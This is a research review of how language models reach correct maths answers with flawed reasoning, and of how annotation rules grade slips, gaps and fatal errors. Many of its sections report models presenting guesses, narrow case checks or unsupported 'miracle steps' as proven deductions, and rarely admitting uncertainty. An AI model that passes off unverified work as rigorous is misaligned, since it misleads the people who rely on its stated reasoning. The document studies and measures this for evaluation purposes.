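In this table, o3 ranks last on final answers alone but first when the steps must also be correct. Its low answer score is probably due in part to a limit of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per response. With a higher limit, o3 passed every check on about 31% of the problems, while o1 stayed at 8%.

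Judges' mistakes can't explain most of the fall. If each of the four judges wrongly failed 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, together they would fail 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of them. Correcting for this would raise o1's score only from 8% to about 10%.

The strictness of the rules probably explains more. On average, 85% of a model's solutions failed the logical gap check, 60% failed the toy case check, 27% failed the approximation check and 7% failed the computation check. The approximation judge's instructions forbid nearly all arithmetic with rounded values. One solution that the paper prints as a violation estimates a sum at 114.7 to show that it exceeds 114. The rounding errors are much smaller than the margin, and many mathematicians would accept the step. QwQ-32B failed the approximation check on 79% of its solutions, although it also failed the logical gap check on about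 70%.

Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Under human graders, the two models had a pooled false-positive rate of 50%, while on IneqMath their separate rates were 90% and 96%. The studies used different problems as well as different grading rules, and inequalities are unusually easy to answer without a proof.

### The right constant from one test point

One bound question asks for the smallest C such that

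abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab ≤ C

for all positive a, b, c, d and e that add up to 5. OpenAI's o4-mini argued that the expression stays the same when the variables rotate, so the maximum must occur where they are all equal. Setting them all to 1 gives 5, and the correct answer is C = 5.

All that the test point establishes is that C can't be less than 5. To show that 5 is enough, one has to rule out a larger value at every other point, and the appeal to symmetry doesn't do this. Applying the same argument to a similar expression shows why. The sum

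ab + bc + cd + de + ea

has the same rotational symmetry and also equals 5 when every variable is 1. But a = b = 2.2 and c = d = e = 0.2 also add up to 5, and they give 5.8. On this problem, o4-mini's argument would have produced a wrong constant.

The reference solution for the original problem covers every case. Since the variables can rotate, let e be the smallest. The expression then equals e(a + c)(b + d) + bc(a + d − e). For a fixed total, a product of positive numbers is largest when they are equal, so the first term is at most e(5 − e)²/4 and the second at most (5 − 2e)³/27. Those two bounds add up to

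5 − 5(e − 1)²(e + 8)/108,

which is never more than 5.

### Later models and milder graders

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used more forgiving grading guidelines, which allowed a limited number of omissions and small mistakes. They asked models for full solutions to 112 final-answer problems from MathArena and kept only the solutions with right answers. The graders were former IMO contestants or people who had reached the last stages of national selection.

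Three models had similar answer accuracy but very different proofs. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by only 8% when graders also required a valid proof, while o3's fell by almost 30%. The paper also states that 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. If that means 59.5% of its right answers, about 40% of its right answers lacked a correct proof. If it means 59.5% of all the problems, the share is about a third, which fits better with the fall of almost 30%. Either way, a careful human audit with a mild rule found many flawed solutions from o3 and few from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

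Newer models do much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports strong results on difficult proof contests. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tested models on 382 final-answer problems, mostly from contests that require proofs. A solution passed if its answer was right and every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 93.4% of the problems, GPT-5.4 on 86.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 72.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60.7%.

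These scores combine wrong answers with incomplete proofs, but they still set an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had answered every problem correctly, at most 6.6% of its right answers could have failed the completeness check. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the limit is 39%, which is too high to be informative.

The ceiling for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on checks by a language model, GPT-OSS-120B. The team compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of GPT-5.4 and settled the disagreements by hand. GPT-OSS-120B was right 93.5% of the time, so its error rate is about as large as the ceiling. The improvement since 2025 is probably real, but no human audit of comparable size confirms a false-positive rate this low.

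### Whether an answer question asks for a proof

Failing any of these solutions may seem unfair, because the question asked for a number, a relation or a list, and the model gave the right one. AIME contestants lose no marks for guessing, testing cases or spotting a pattern.

The objection is quite persuasive for the problem about f(2016)/2016. The phrase "*the* value" implies that there is only one. If there is, any function that meets the conditions must give that value, and the model had found such a function. Its guess becomes a valid deduction when the examiner's wording is added as a premise, although the model didn't present it that way.

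Relation questions have a similar weakness. In one of them, GPT-4.1 tested a few sets of values. The two sides were equal when every variable was 1, which rules out < and >. In another test the left side was smaller, which rules out = and ≥. These two tests left only two of the six options, ≤ and "none of the above", and the model chose ≤. It wrote that the tests "strongly support" this, which is true, but they don't prove it.

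The same defence fails for the problem with five variables, whose wording implies that a smallest C exists but not that the maximum occurs where the variables are equal. The defence also fails when a question asks for *all* solutions, because a correct list must be complete. One IMO problem asks for all pairs (a, p), with p prime, for which pᵃ + a⁴ is a perfect square. The model found the four correct pairs but never properly ruled out others. IMO examiners mark proofs, so the graders applied the contest's own standard to the IMO problems.

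Guo and colleagues asked models for complete reasoning steps, Sheng and colleagues for rigorous ones, and Dekoninck and colleagues for full solutions. When Petrov and colleagues instead told models to be as brief as possible, the median model's score fell by 10.9 percentage points and the worst-affected model's by 31.7, because the models left out important steps or asserted them without proof. Some solutions therefore fail because the prompt encouraged the model to leave out steps it could have justified. A difference in prompts can't explain the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, since both received the same one.

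A model could partly answer the objection by admitting that it had guessed, which would be an honest reply to someone who wanted only a number. The models rarely made any such admission. Among more than 1,700 incorrect proofs in the whole Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 in which the model admitted that it couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

The objection is best taken as a reason to separate unproved claims from false ones. In *Right Is Not Enough*, guessing accounts for 34.1% of all flawed solutions. If it accounts for the same share of the 59 false positives, excusing every guess would remove about 20 of them and leave 39 out of 117, lowering the false-positive rate from 50% to 33%. Excusing all unproved claims could lower the rate further, because the broad category of logical fallacies may include steps that were true but unproved.

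## Right answers reached by guessing, searching or leaping

Some solutions reach the right answer without a single false statement, because the fault is a step that isn't there. One problem asks how many pairs of positive real numbers (a, b) satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found the pair a = 1/2, b = 1 by trial, tried some alternatives that failed, and wrote that no other pair works. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, count this as a false-positive solution. The claim is true, but a few failed trials can't rule out infinitely many other pairs.

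The missing step is short. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the three factors are at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab). These bounds multiply to 32ab, so each factor must equal its bound. That happens only when the two numbers added in each factor are equal, so 2a = 1 and 2b = 2, and the only pair is a = 1/2, b = 1.

### Six types of failure in 680 solutions

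Mang and colleagues drew up a list of such failures. They took 170 questions from AIME, MATH, OlympiadBench (a set of olympiad problems) and the AMC, an easier contest that leads to AIME. They collected four solutions to each from a small Qwen3 model that they had trained with rewards for right answers alone. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the solutions with reference solutions, explain how flawed reasoning had still produced right answers, and draft a list of types. Four PhD students judged each solution and assigned the flawed ones to a type on the list or to "other", with an explanation. The team then revised the list to cover the "other" cases and counted each type.

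| Type | What the solution does | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Uses an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Gets the right number by an invalid method, as with 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | States a general rule after testing a few cases | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Jumps to a correct expression that the earlier steps don't lead to | 21 |
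| Unverified assumptions | Assumes something convenient, such as that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that the answer happens not to depend on | 15 |

Neglected preconditions, overgeneralisation and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 cases, and a solution can have any of these flaws without containing a false line. The most common type is often also the least serious. A grader who excused every unchecked division would accept about a quarter of the flawed solutions.

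Separate counts in the paper show that the annotators rejected 152 of the model's 403 right answers, a false-positive rate of 38%. The paper doesn't explain why the types add up to only 131. The pooled rate for this model and a second version trained to reason more soundly was 14% on MATH, 41% on AIME, 45% on the AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench.

The team also reports that the second version produced 71% fewer miracle steps, but that count relies on Gemini's judgements. Gemini flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that annotators called flawed. It also flagged 93 that they called sound, about a quarter of everything it flagged. The paper describes these false positives as very few, apparently because the 98% precision it quotes is for the solutions that Gemini passed.

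### A jump to the right answer

In one miracle step, the model sets up an equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives x = 73, which is correct. The numbers come from a 2024 AIME problem about a town of 900 residents who own items of up to four kinds. Everyone owns at least one kind, 437 people own exactly two and 234 own exactly three. Adding up the owners of each kind gives 2,024, and the task is to find how many people own all four. Subtracting everyone's extra items must leave one item per person:

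2024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x = 900,

which gives x = 73. The model had written 3600 where the 900 should be. Its own equation does lead to −827, and nothing in the written work leads to 73.

The paper's main example is less clear-cut. The problem is to find all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to themselves, that satisfy a complicated equation for every n. The model tried f(n) = n with g(n) = n, then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n. Both fail at n = 1. Its third try, f(n) = n with g(n) = 1, satisfies the equation at n = 1, and the model declared it a solution.

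The pair is correct, but the test was weak, because f(n) = 2n − 1 with g(n) = n also passes at n = 1 but fails at n = 2. The model's attempted proof that there were no other solutions wrongly treated f(f(n)) as n², which gave n² + 1 = n + 1. If correct, that equation would have refuted the model's own answer, but the solution still stated that the answer was the only one.

Mang and colleagues call the third try a miracle step because no derivation comes before it. The model could also have been working through a list of simple functions until the third one worked. To test whether models have access to answers they haven't derived, the team made the small model answer with no written steps and kept its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other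 false positives.

The team thinks the model had partly memorised the answers in training, but concedes the evidence is only correlational. Sixty-four attempts is generous, and 21 miracle steps is a small sample for this kind of comparison. The written argument for 73 fails regardless of how the model got that answer.

Stronger models make such leaps too. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that the small model had sometimes answered correctly but never by sound reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. Annotators found flaws in the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These shares are weak evidence about ordinary problems, because the team chose questions that tend to attract lucky answers. The annotators also found o4-mini's solutions so terse that they were hard to assess.

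### Judging a step by the role it plays

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader class of shortcut, which it calls solution hacking. A solution is a hack if it reaches the right answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut in place of the ability the problem is meant to test. The definition comes with three questions. Does the shortcut replace an essential step or an incidental one? Does it bypass the tested ability or exercise it in an unexpected way? Does the reasoning establish the answer or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

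Whether a technique is acceptable depends on how the solver uses it. For example, numerical calculation is fine for checking a result the solver has already derived, but not for replacing the derivation. The team sorted hacks into five strategies and a leftover group. The percentages are shares of 405 hacked maths solutions.

- **Formula guessing (44%)** means asserting a formula and then fitting or checking it. Asked for the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle, a model stated a "known" formula, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted.
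- **Answer guessing (25%)** means proposing an answer and checking that it fits, without ruling out others.
- **Numerical search (9%)** means homing in on the answer by repeated calculation where the problem calls for a derivation.
- **Pattern guessing (8%)** means extending a few cases to a general rule. One model saw a sequence begin 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and guessed a formula involving the golden ratio.
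- **Enumeration (7%)** means going through candidates, often stopping at the first that fits.
- **Other shortcuts (7%)** include quietly solving a simpler problem.

The shares are rough. An early version of the team's automatic judge and a human expert agreed that 67 solutions were hacks, but they agreed on the strategy in only 48% of them.

### When a search is a proof

Checking the same cases can be a guess or part of a proof. Suppose a solver must find all positive whole numbers n for which 2ⁿ = n². She tries 1 to 10 and finds that 2 and 4 work. If she stops there, she hasn't ruled out larger numbers such as 11 or 5,000. But 2⁵ is larger than 5², and from there each increase of 1 in n doubles the left side while multiplying the right side by less than 2. Adding this argument to her checks makes a complete proof.

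One of Mang and colleagues' questions uses a triangle of numbers in which each row begins and ends with 1, and every other entry is one more than the sum of the two above it. The task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 listed values, noticed that row 21 matched row 1, and claimed without proof that the values repeat.

A single match doesn't prove that the last digits repeat. The row sums begin 1, 2, 5, 12, 27, so rows 2 and 4 both end in 2, but the rows after them end in 5 and 7. The match at row 21 is better evidence because of how the sums grow, which the models needed one more sentence to explain. Each sum is twice the previous sum plus n − 1, where n is the previous row's number, so its last digit depends only on the last digits of the previous sum and of n. Rows 1 and 21 agree on both, so the last digits repeat every 20 rows, and row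 2023 ends in 5 like row 3.

Completeness also casts doubt on Ren and colleagues' example of hacking in mathematics. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues object that the search replaces the intended derivation and verifies only that the primes have the given product.

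That check is enough, however, because a whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so no other six primes could have the same product. If the model tested the candidates correctly, its solution is valid, and a process key that requires only sound reasoning should pass it. The solution may still not use the number theory the examiner wanted to test, so a hack in this sense is not always a false-positive solution.

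An even clearer example is the AIME 2025 problem of counting the triples (a, b, c) of positive whole numbers up to 729 for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 2,187. A computer program can prove the answer by checking all 387 million triples. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, an assessment of xAI's model by the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that xAI should not have reported AIME scores the model achieved with a programming tool, because the contest is meant to be done by hand. This is a fair complaint about what the score measures, but it gives no reason to doubt the count.

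### How often the judges found hacks

To measure hacking at scale, Ren and colleagues used a panel of three models: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The panel decided by majority vote, and no model judged its own solutions. The team compared the panel's verdicts with those of 21 PhD-level experts on 300 solutions in maths, physics and chemistry. The experts called 46% of the maths solutions hacks, but this isn't an estimate of how common hacks are, because the team deliberately included many solutions that an earlier judge had flagged.

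The panel agreed with the experts 75% of the time overall and 80% in maths. It caught 63 of the 103 hacks and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions. An earlier judge had missed a solution that claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An expert did the arithmetic and found that it was 23² × 1867. Only one expert labelled each solution, so it is unclear how many disagreements were the experts' mistakes.

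The paper treats the panel's rates as lower bounds because the panel's misses outnumbered its false flags. But in batches with fewer hacks, false flags can outnumber misses, which makes the reported rate too high. With the same error rates, 1,000 solutions that included 100 hacks would produce about 61 correct flags and 152 false ones, so the panel would report 21% instead of 10%. The error rates probably vary, since the panel flagged very few solutions to easy problems, and a separate correction for the earlier judge raised its estimate for maths from 31% to about 37%. Even so, the rates, especially the low ones, are better read as estimates than as minimums.

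The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. For maths alone, the figures were 0.5%, 38.3% and 41.3%. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, despite the paper's definition. The table below separates out the right answers for nine of the eleven models, using the competition and Humanity's Last Exam problems in all three sciences.

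| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged | Right and not flagged | Maths solutions flagged, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% | 26% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% | 47% |
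| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% | 71% |

GPT-5.5 has the most right answers, but Kimi-K3 moves ahead when flagged solutions don't count. GPT-4.1's flagged share of 44.1% is based on only about 32 right answers. Some hacks are sound, so the flagged shares are not quite false-positive rates. The gap between the two may be modest in maths, where numerical search and enumeration together account for about 16% of hacks.

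### Low marks for right answers

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured this differently in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* and found a lower figure. They wrote 150 problems about logic, constraints and construction, each with a short list of essential steps, and collected solutions from 14 models. Of the 2,100 solutions, 996 had the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro marked each step as valid or not, and a formula turned the marks into a score out of 10. Among the 996 solutions with the right answer, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less, and the paper calls these lucky guesses.

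A model can get a low score without having guessed. The formula starts with 10 times the share of valid steps, then deducts up to 3 points if the solution is longer or shorter than the reference, and up to 5 for the first error, with more deducted the earlier it comes. Suppose the reference has five steps and a model writes ten, of which only the first is invalid. Its score is 9 − 3 − 5 = 1, even if the error was a slip that nothing else depended on.

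Omitting the decisive step can lower the score much less. A model that writes four valid steps and omits the fifth loses about 1.5 points for length and scores 8.5. The 66 solutions may therefore include some long-winded but mostly sound work, and the other 930 may include some leaps. The judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.64, which is too weak to settle individual cases.

### Mathematicians read o3-mini's working

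In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked 14 mathematicians to examine 29 chains of thought from OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. The problems came from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems whose answers a program can check. Thirteen of the chains ended in the right answer.

The reviewers rated how far the model had been "cheesing", or more or less guessing the answer without all the intended reasoning. Ho and colleagues report some cheesing in a substantial minority of the 13 right answers and none in more than half, which implies at most six cases. In one, the model formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. The reviewer thought a human mathematician would have gone on to look for a proof.

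These were raw chains of thought, though, not solutions written for a reader. A mathematician's rough notes are full of unproved conjectures too. The reviews are good evidence of how o3-mini found its answers, but they can't show whether it would have presented the conjecture as proven in a finished solution.

### Whether a good guess is an error

Guessing well takes mathematical skill. One reviewer said o3-mini had a mathematician's curiosity and was good at finding low-effort experiments that give a way into a problem. Ren and colleagues suspect that training with rewards for right answers encourages guessing, but they haven't tested this. One model in their study wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed", then proposed a candidate and checked it.

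A guess is also a mathematical error if the solver presents it as a deduction. A solver who writes "Therefore there is only one pair" wrongly claims that the trials imply the conclusion, and a process key should fail the solution for an invalid inference. A solver who writes "I found one pair and no others, so the answer is probably 1" accurately reports incomplete work. A process key should fail that solution only if its rule requires a justification, in which case the task should ask for one.

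Ren and colleagues also told the three panel models that only a proper derivation would count, and let them reply that they could not solve the problem rigorously. Under the strictest prompt, the share of right answers in maths fell from 52.8% to 44.0%, while the share that were right and not flagged fell only from 41.8% to 40.6%. The models declined to answer 27.7% of the problems. Most of the right answers that disappeared had apparently been guesses that the models couldn't replace with a derivation.

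A milder prompt, which allowed complete enumeration where that was the intended method, kept the share of right answers at 51.5% and raised the unflagged share to 44.6%. The models had therefore probably guessed some answers that they could have derived. Knowing the rule may also have made them better at writing solutions that looked rigorous to the panel.

A problem can also discourage guessing by having a large exact integer as its answer. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, a report Naskręcki produced with the AI tool Claude Code, describes 11 attempts at a problem of this kind that he wrote for FrontierMath. Three attempts extrapolated from small cases and missed the answer by between 6.4% and 6.8%, so a grader could reject them using the answer key alone. The only correct attempt found all seven steps of the official solution but described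 its result as "our best guess", so a grader who took that phrase literally would have failed the best solution.

Problem setters can't block shortcuts they don't know about. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Mathematicians build on published results all the time, so if the preprint is correct and applies to the problem, a grader has no reason to fail the solution for using it, though the author may need to replace the problem.

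## Slips, gaps and fatal errors: where annotation rules draw the line

When graders find a fault in a solution with a right answer, they still have to decide whether the solution fails. Experimenters write annotation rules so that different graders will reach the same verdict, and these verdicts become the process key. But the rules differ, sometimes so much that two rules rank the same pair of faults in opposite order.

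A short problem shows where annotation rules differ. What is the remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 3? Few people would divide this 31-digit number by hand, but a proof that the answer is 1 takes only a few lines.

### Four solutions to one problem

All four solutions below end in the right answer, so an answer key would pass them all.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2¹⁰⁰ = 4⁵⁰ | 4 leaves remainder 1 | A product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1, so the answer is 1 |
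| Version B | 2¹⁰⁰ = (2⁴)²⁵ | 2⁴ = 19, which leaves remainder 1 | As in Version A |
| Version C | 2, 4, 8 and 16 leave remainders 2, 1, 2 and 1 | The pattern continues, so even exponents give remainder 1 | 100 is even, so the answer is 1 |
| Version D | A power of 2 leaves the same remainder as its exponent | 100 leaves remainder 1 | So the answer is 1 |

Version A is sound. Its third step holds because (3m + 1)(3n + 1) = 3(3mn + m + n) + 1.

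Version B has an arithmetic mistake: it gives 2⁴ as 19 instead of 16. The two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 3, and the rest of the solution is right. But the mistake isn't quite a slip, if a slip is a mistake that nothing else depends on, because the solver goes on to use the 19. If the solver had written 18, the same method would have given a remainder of 0.

Version C contains no false statement, but it does not explain why the pattern continues. One sentence would be enough to explain that doubling turns a remainder of 1 into 2, and a remainder of 2 into 4, which is equivalent to 1.

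Version D relies on the false rule that a power of 2 leaves the same remainder on division by 3 as its exponent does. The rule fails for 2¹, which leaves 2, while its exponent leaves 1. It works only for the third of exponents that leave 4 or 5 on division by 6, and 100 happens to be one of them. For 2¹⁰² it would give a remainder of 0, although no power of 2 is a multiple of 3.

### Steps, first errors and whole solutions

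The rules differ first in what they label. PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), has a positive, neutral or negative label for each step. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computations in it are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. If Version A had opened with the remark that 2¹⁰⁰ is even, that step would have been neutral, because it is true but doesn't help.

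In the first phase, labellers built up solutions from candidate steps and could write their own step if every candidate was negative. They often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made little progress. In the second phase, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

Other rules produce coarser labels. *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of 3,400 solutions for testing automatic graders, records only where the first error occurs, if there is one. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, asked graders to judge the whole solution, identify the first wrong step and explain the mistake. Their 2,999 solutions all came from one small model, MetaMath-7B, working on grade-school problems and variations on them.

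In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had graders label all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. A solution passes only if every step does. Graders passed 58% of the steps but apparently only 42 of the solutions, or 21%. The paper doesn't give the number of solutions that passed, but it can be inferred from the accuracies of the 23 general-purpose language models prompted to judge them, which are all multiples of 1/42 on correct solutions and 1/158 on incorrect ones. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions.

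Annotation rules also differ on how to grade the steps after the first error. *AutoPRM* (2024), which borrows DeepMind's idea of a first major mistake, marks every later step as incorrect. Pandit and colleagues fail only the later steps that depend on the mistake.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, object to stopping at the first error. They collected 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems, and argue that such proofs often contain a trivial mistake before the one that ruins the argument. If a solution wrote 2⁴ = 19 in passing and then relied on Version D's false rule, a first-error label would mark the 19. Kong and colleagues' graders instead read the whole proof, record the first fatal error, and list any lesser errors before it.

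These choices matter more when many solutions with right answers contain a fault. *ProcessBench* has the clearest figures on how often this happens, because its graders read solutions to problems from four sources of increasing difficulty.

| Source of problems | Solutions with right answers | Labelled flawed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
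| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The rate was higher on harder problems for every model, and no model stood out as worse than the rest. *ProcessBench* presents this as the first evidence of the pattern that its authors knew of. The 2022 audit of Minerva had hinted at it, but with only 20 problems at each level. The samples in *ProcessBench* are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

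The 1,700 solutions in the table are half of the collection, and the other half have wrong answers. Grading by answer key alone would therefore mislabel 521 of the 3,400 solutions, or about 15%.

### When a false line matters

Versions B and D both contain a false statement, and some rules always count that as an error. The second step of Version B is incorrect, so a PRM800K labeller has to mark it negative. Pandit and colleagues tell graders to document every error, "no matter how minor". They also give no credit for later work based on a mistake, whereas school examiners often do, under the name "error carried forward". In their example, a solver writes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, and both steps count as incorrect. Graders following this rule would therefore mark both the second and third steps of Version B incorrect.

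A rule from an automatic system leads to the same verdict. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a procedure in which a language model writes a solution, checks it, and revises it until it passes the check repeatedly. Huang and Yang report that the procedure solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of three models.

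The prompt for the checking stage divides faults into critical errors and justification gaps. A critical error breaks the logical chain of the proof. One of the prompt's examples is inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0 because 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 0. Another is 2 + 3 = 6, and 2⁴ = 19 is the same kind of mistake. After finding a critical error, the checker ignores any steps that rely on it but still examines independent parts of the proof, such as a separate case.

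Deciding whether Version B's conclusion relies on the 19 is harder than it looks. As written, it does, because the solver works out the remainder of 19 and continues from there. But correcting the 19 to 16 requires no other changes. Version D can't be repaired the same way, because once its first step is corrected to say that even exponents give remainder 1, the second step, which divides 100 by 3, has no purpose.

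Graders will call Version B's mistake fatal if they judge the text as written, but a slip if they judge the method. A rule that mentions only "dependence" leaves them to choose between these readings.

Kong and colleagues classify errors by how easily someone could repair the proof. A fatal error invalidates the overall reasoning or prevents the proof from establishing its conclusion. A recoverable error is a local fault that a minor correction or some extra justification would fix without changing the main strategy. By these definitions, Version D's error is fatal and Version B's is recoverable, because their examples of recoverable errors include minor algebraic mistakes.

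One of the proofs in the paper has an error of each kind. A model tried to prove that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It mixed up two sign conventions, which is recoverable. The fatal error was that it showed a shortest curve would have to be a circle but didn't show that a shortest curve exists. The same kind of reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number. Any whole number N above 1 can't be the largest, because N² is larger, so 1 is the only candidate left.

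How easy a solution is to repair, however, depends on who repairs it. An expert could fix Version D in seconds by replacing it with Version A. The condition that a repair must keep the main strategy rules this out, but only if graders agree on what the strategy was. Kong and colleagues have graders flag uncertain cases for discussion.

The annotation guidelines state that a recoverable error need not invalidate a proof, but the benchmark's binary verdicts don't reflect this distinction. A proof counts as correct only if it has no errors of either kind, so Version B gets the same verdict as Version D.

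Zeng and colleagues instead judge each step by whether the right answer is still attainable after it. If it is, the step is positive or neutral, and a negative step is one that leaves the path to the correct solution. Taken literally, this test can't detect a false-positive solution, because the right answer is still attainable after every step of a solution that reaches it, including the false first step in Version D.

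The annotation manual makes up for this by having graders confirm that correct steps led to the result and by listing types of error, including wrong formulas, misread problems and calculation errors such as 11 × 11 = 133. Versions B and D both fail on that basis. The manual permits redundancy, and one solution in the paper passes even though it gives its answer four times in a row.

DeepMind's definition of a major mistake has a similar weakness. Its clause about steps the solver would have to undo can't apply when the solver reached the right answer without undoing anything, so only the clause about incorrect information covers false-positive solutions.

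### When a true line needs a reason

Version C has no false lines, so the verdict depends on how much explanation the rule requires. The definitions in *Let's Verify Step by Step* don't mention justification. Version C's second step is true and easy to check, so one labeller could call it positive. Another could object that it isn't reasonable to extend a pattern from four cases to a hundred.

A rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) is more explicit about how much work a reader should have to do. Graders should mark a step as bad if checking it would take a lot of effort, such as detailed calculations or a search for an obscure reference. Version C would probably pass, since checking its claim takes a moment's thought.

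According to *LeanPRM* (2026), the *ProcessBench* labels don't count a missing reason as an error unless it makes the solution invalid. Under this rule, graders of Version C must still decide whether leaving out the explanation of the pattern makes the solution invalid. The conclusion is true either way, but the written argument doesn't establish it without the explanation.

*LeanPRM* uses a stricter rule, labelling the first step that lacks a justification. The paper describes automatic graders trained with the help of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It suggests that the stricter rule explains most of the gap between its grader's results and the *ProcessBench* labels. Three successive versions of the grader placed 158, 236 and 379 flags before the reference step.

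That rise could mean that the grader was getting better at spotting true but unjustified steps, or that it was raising more unfounded objections. The first version also had different training data from the other two. The paper acknowledges that its explanation is untested and that someone would need to read the early flags to settle the question.

Pandit and colleagues tell graders how to handle "hand-wavy" steps, in which a solver claims that a new result follows by the same argument as an earlier one. Graders must check that the earlier argument really does carry over, and can pass the step if it does. A solver who had shown that multiplying by 4 leaves the remainder unchanged and then wrote "and so on" could pass under this rule. Version C would probably fail, because it gives only four results, with no argument to carry over, and the instructions count an unfounded logical leap as an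 error. In a similar case from the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for one input and then asserted it in general, and the human graders caught the mistake.

An omitted case is hard to label in a step-by-step annotation because the missing text can't be marked. Pandit and colleagues tell graders to mark the proof's conclusion as incorrect instead. If the omission affects only an intermediate result, graders mark the step that states that result and any later steps that depend on it.

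Under Huang and Yang's rules, Version C has a justification gap. The checker notes the gap, assumes that the pattern continues, and verifies the rest. The prompt also requires rigorous justification for every step and rejects educated guesses, so the checker would call the solution incomplete. But the system rejects a solution only for persistent critical errors or major gaps, and Huang and Yang don't define the boundary between major and minor gaps. They admit that minor gaps "may not even be well defined", since a minor gap can also be a concise argument.

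Version C fits both of Kong and colleagues' categories. It is recoverable because an extra sentence would complete it without changing the strategy. But their examples of fatal errors include an unjustified implication that is essential to the argument, and "the pattern continues" fits that description.

The two rules can therefore rank Versions B and C in opposite orders. Huang and Yang's rule treats the error in Version B as critical but lets the checker overlook the gap in Version C. Kong and colleagues' rule treats the error in Version B as recoverable but may treat the gap in Version C as fatal.

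The right order depends largely on the intended reader. A mathematician reading a research paper needs no proof that powers of 2 alternate between two remainders on division by 3, and would be more annoyed by the 19. In an exam on proof by induction, the missing reason is what the question tests. Telling solvers in advance who the reader is makes the rule fairer. Kong and colleagues do this by telling models not to skip computations and to use only well-known theorems, roughly those with a Wikipedia page. They also forbid results from papers that wouldn't come up at school or in elementary university courses, which seems too strict for the doctoral exam questions in their set.

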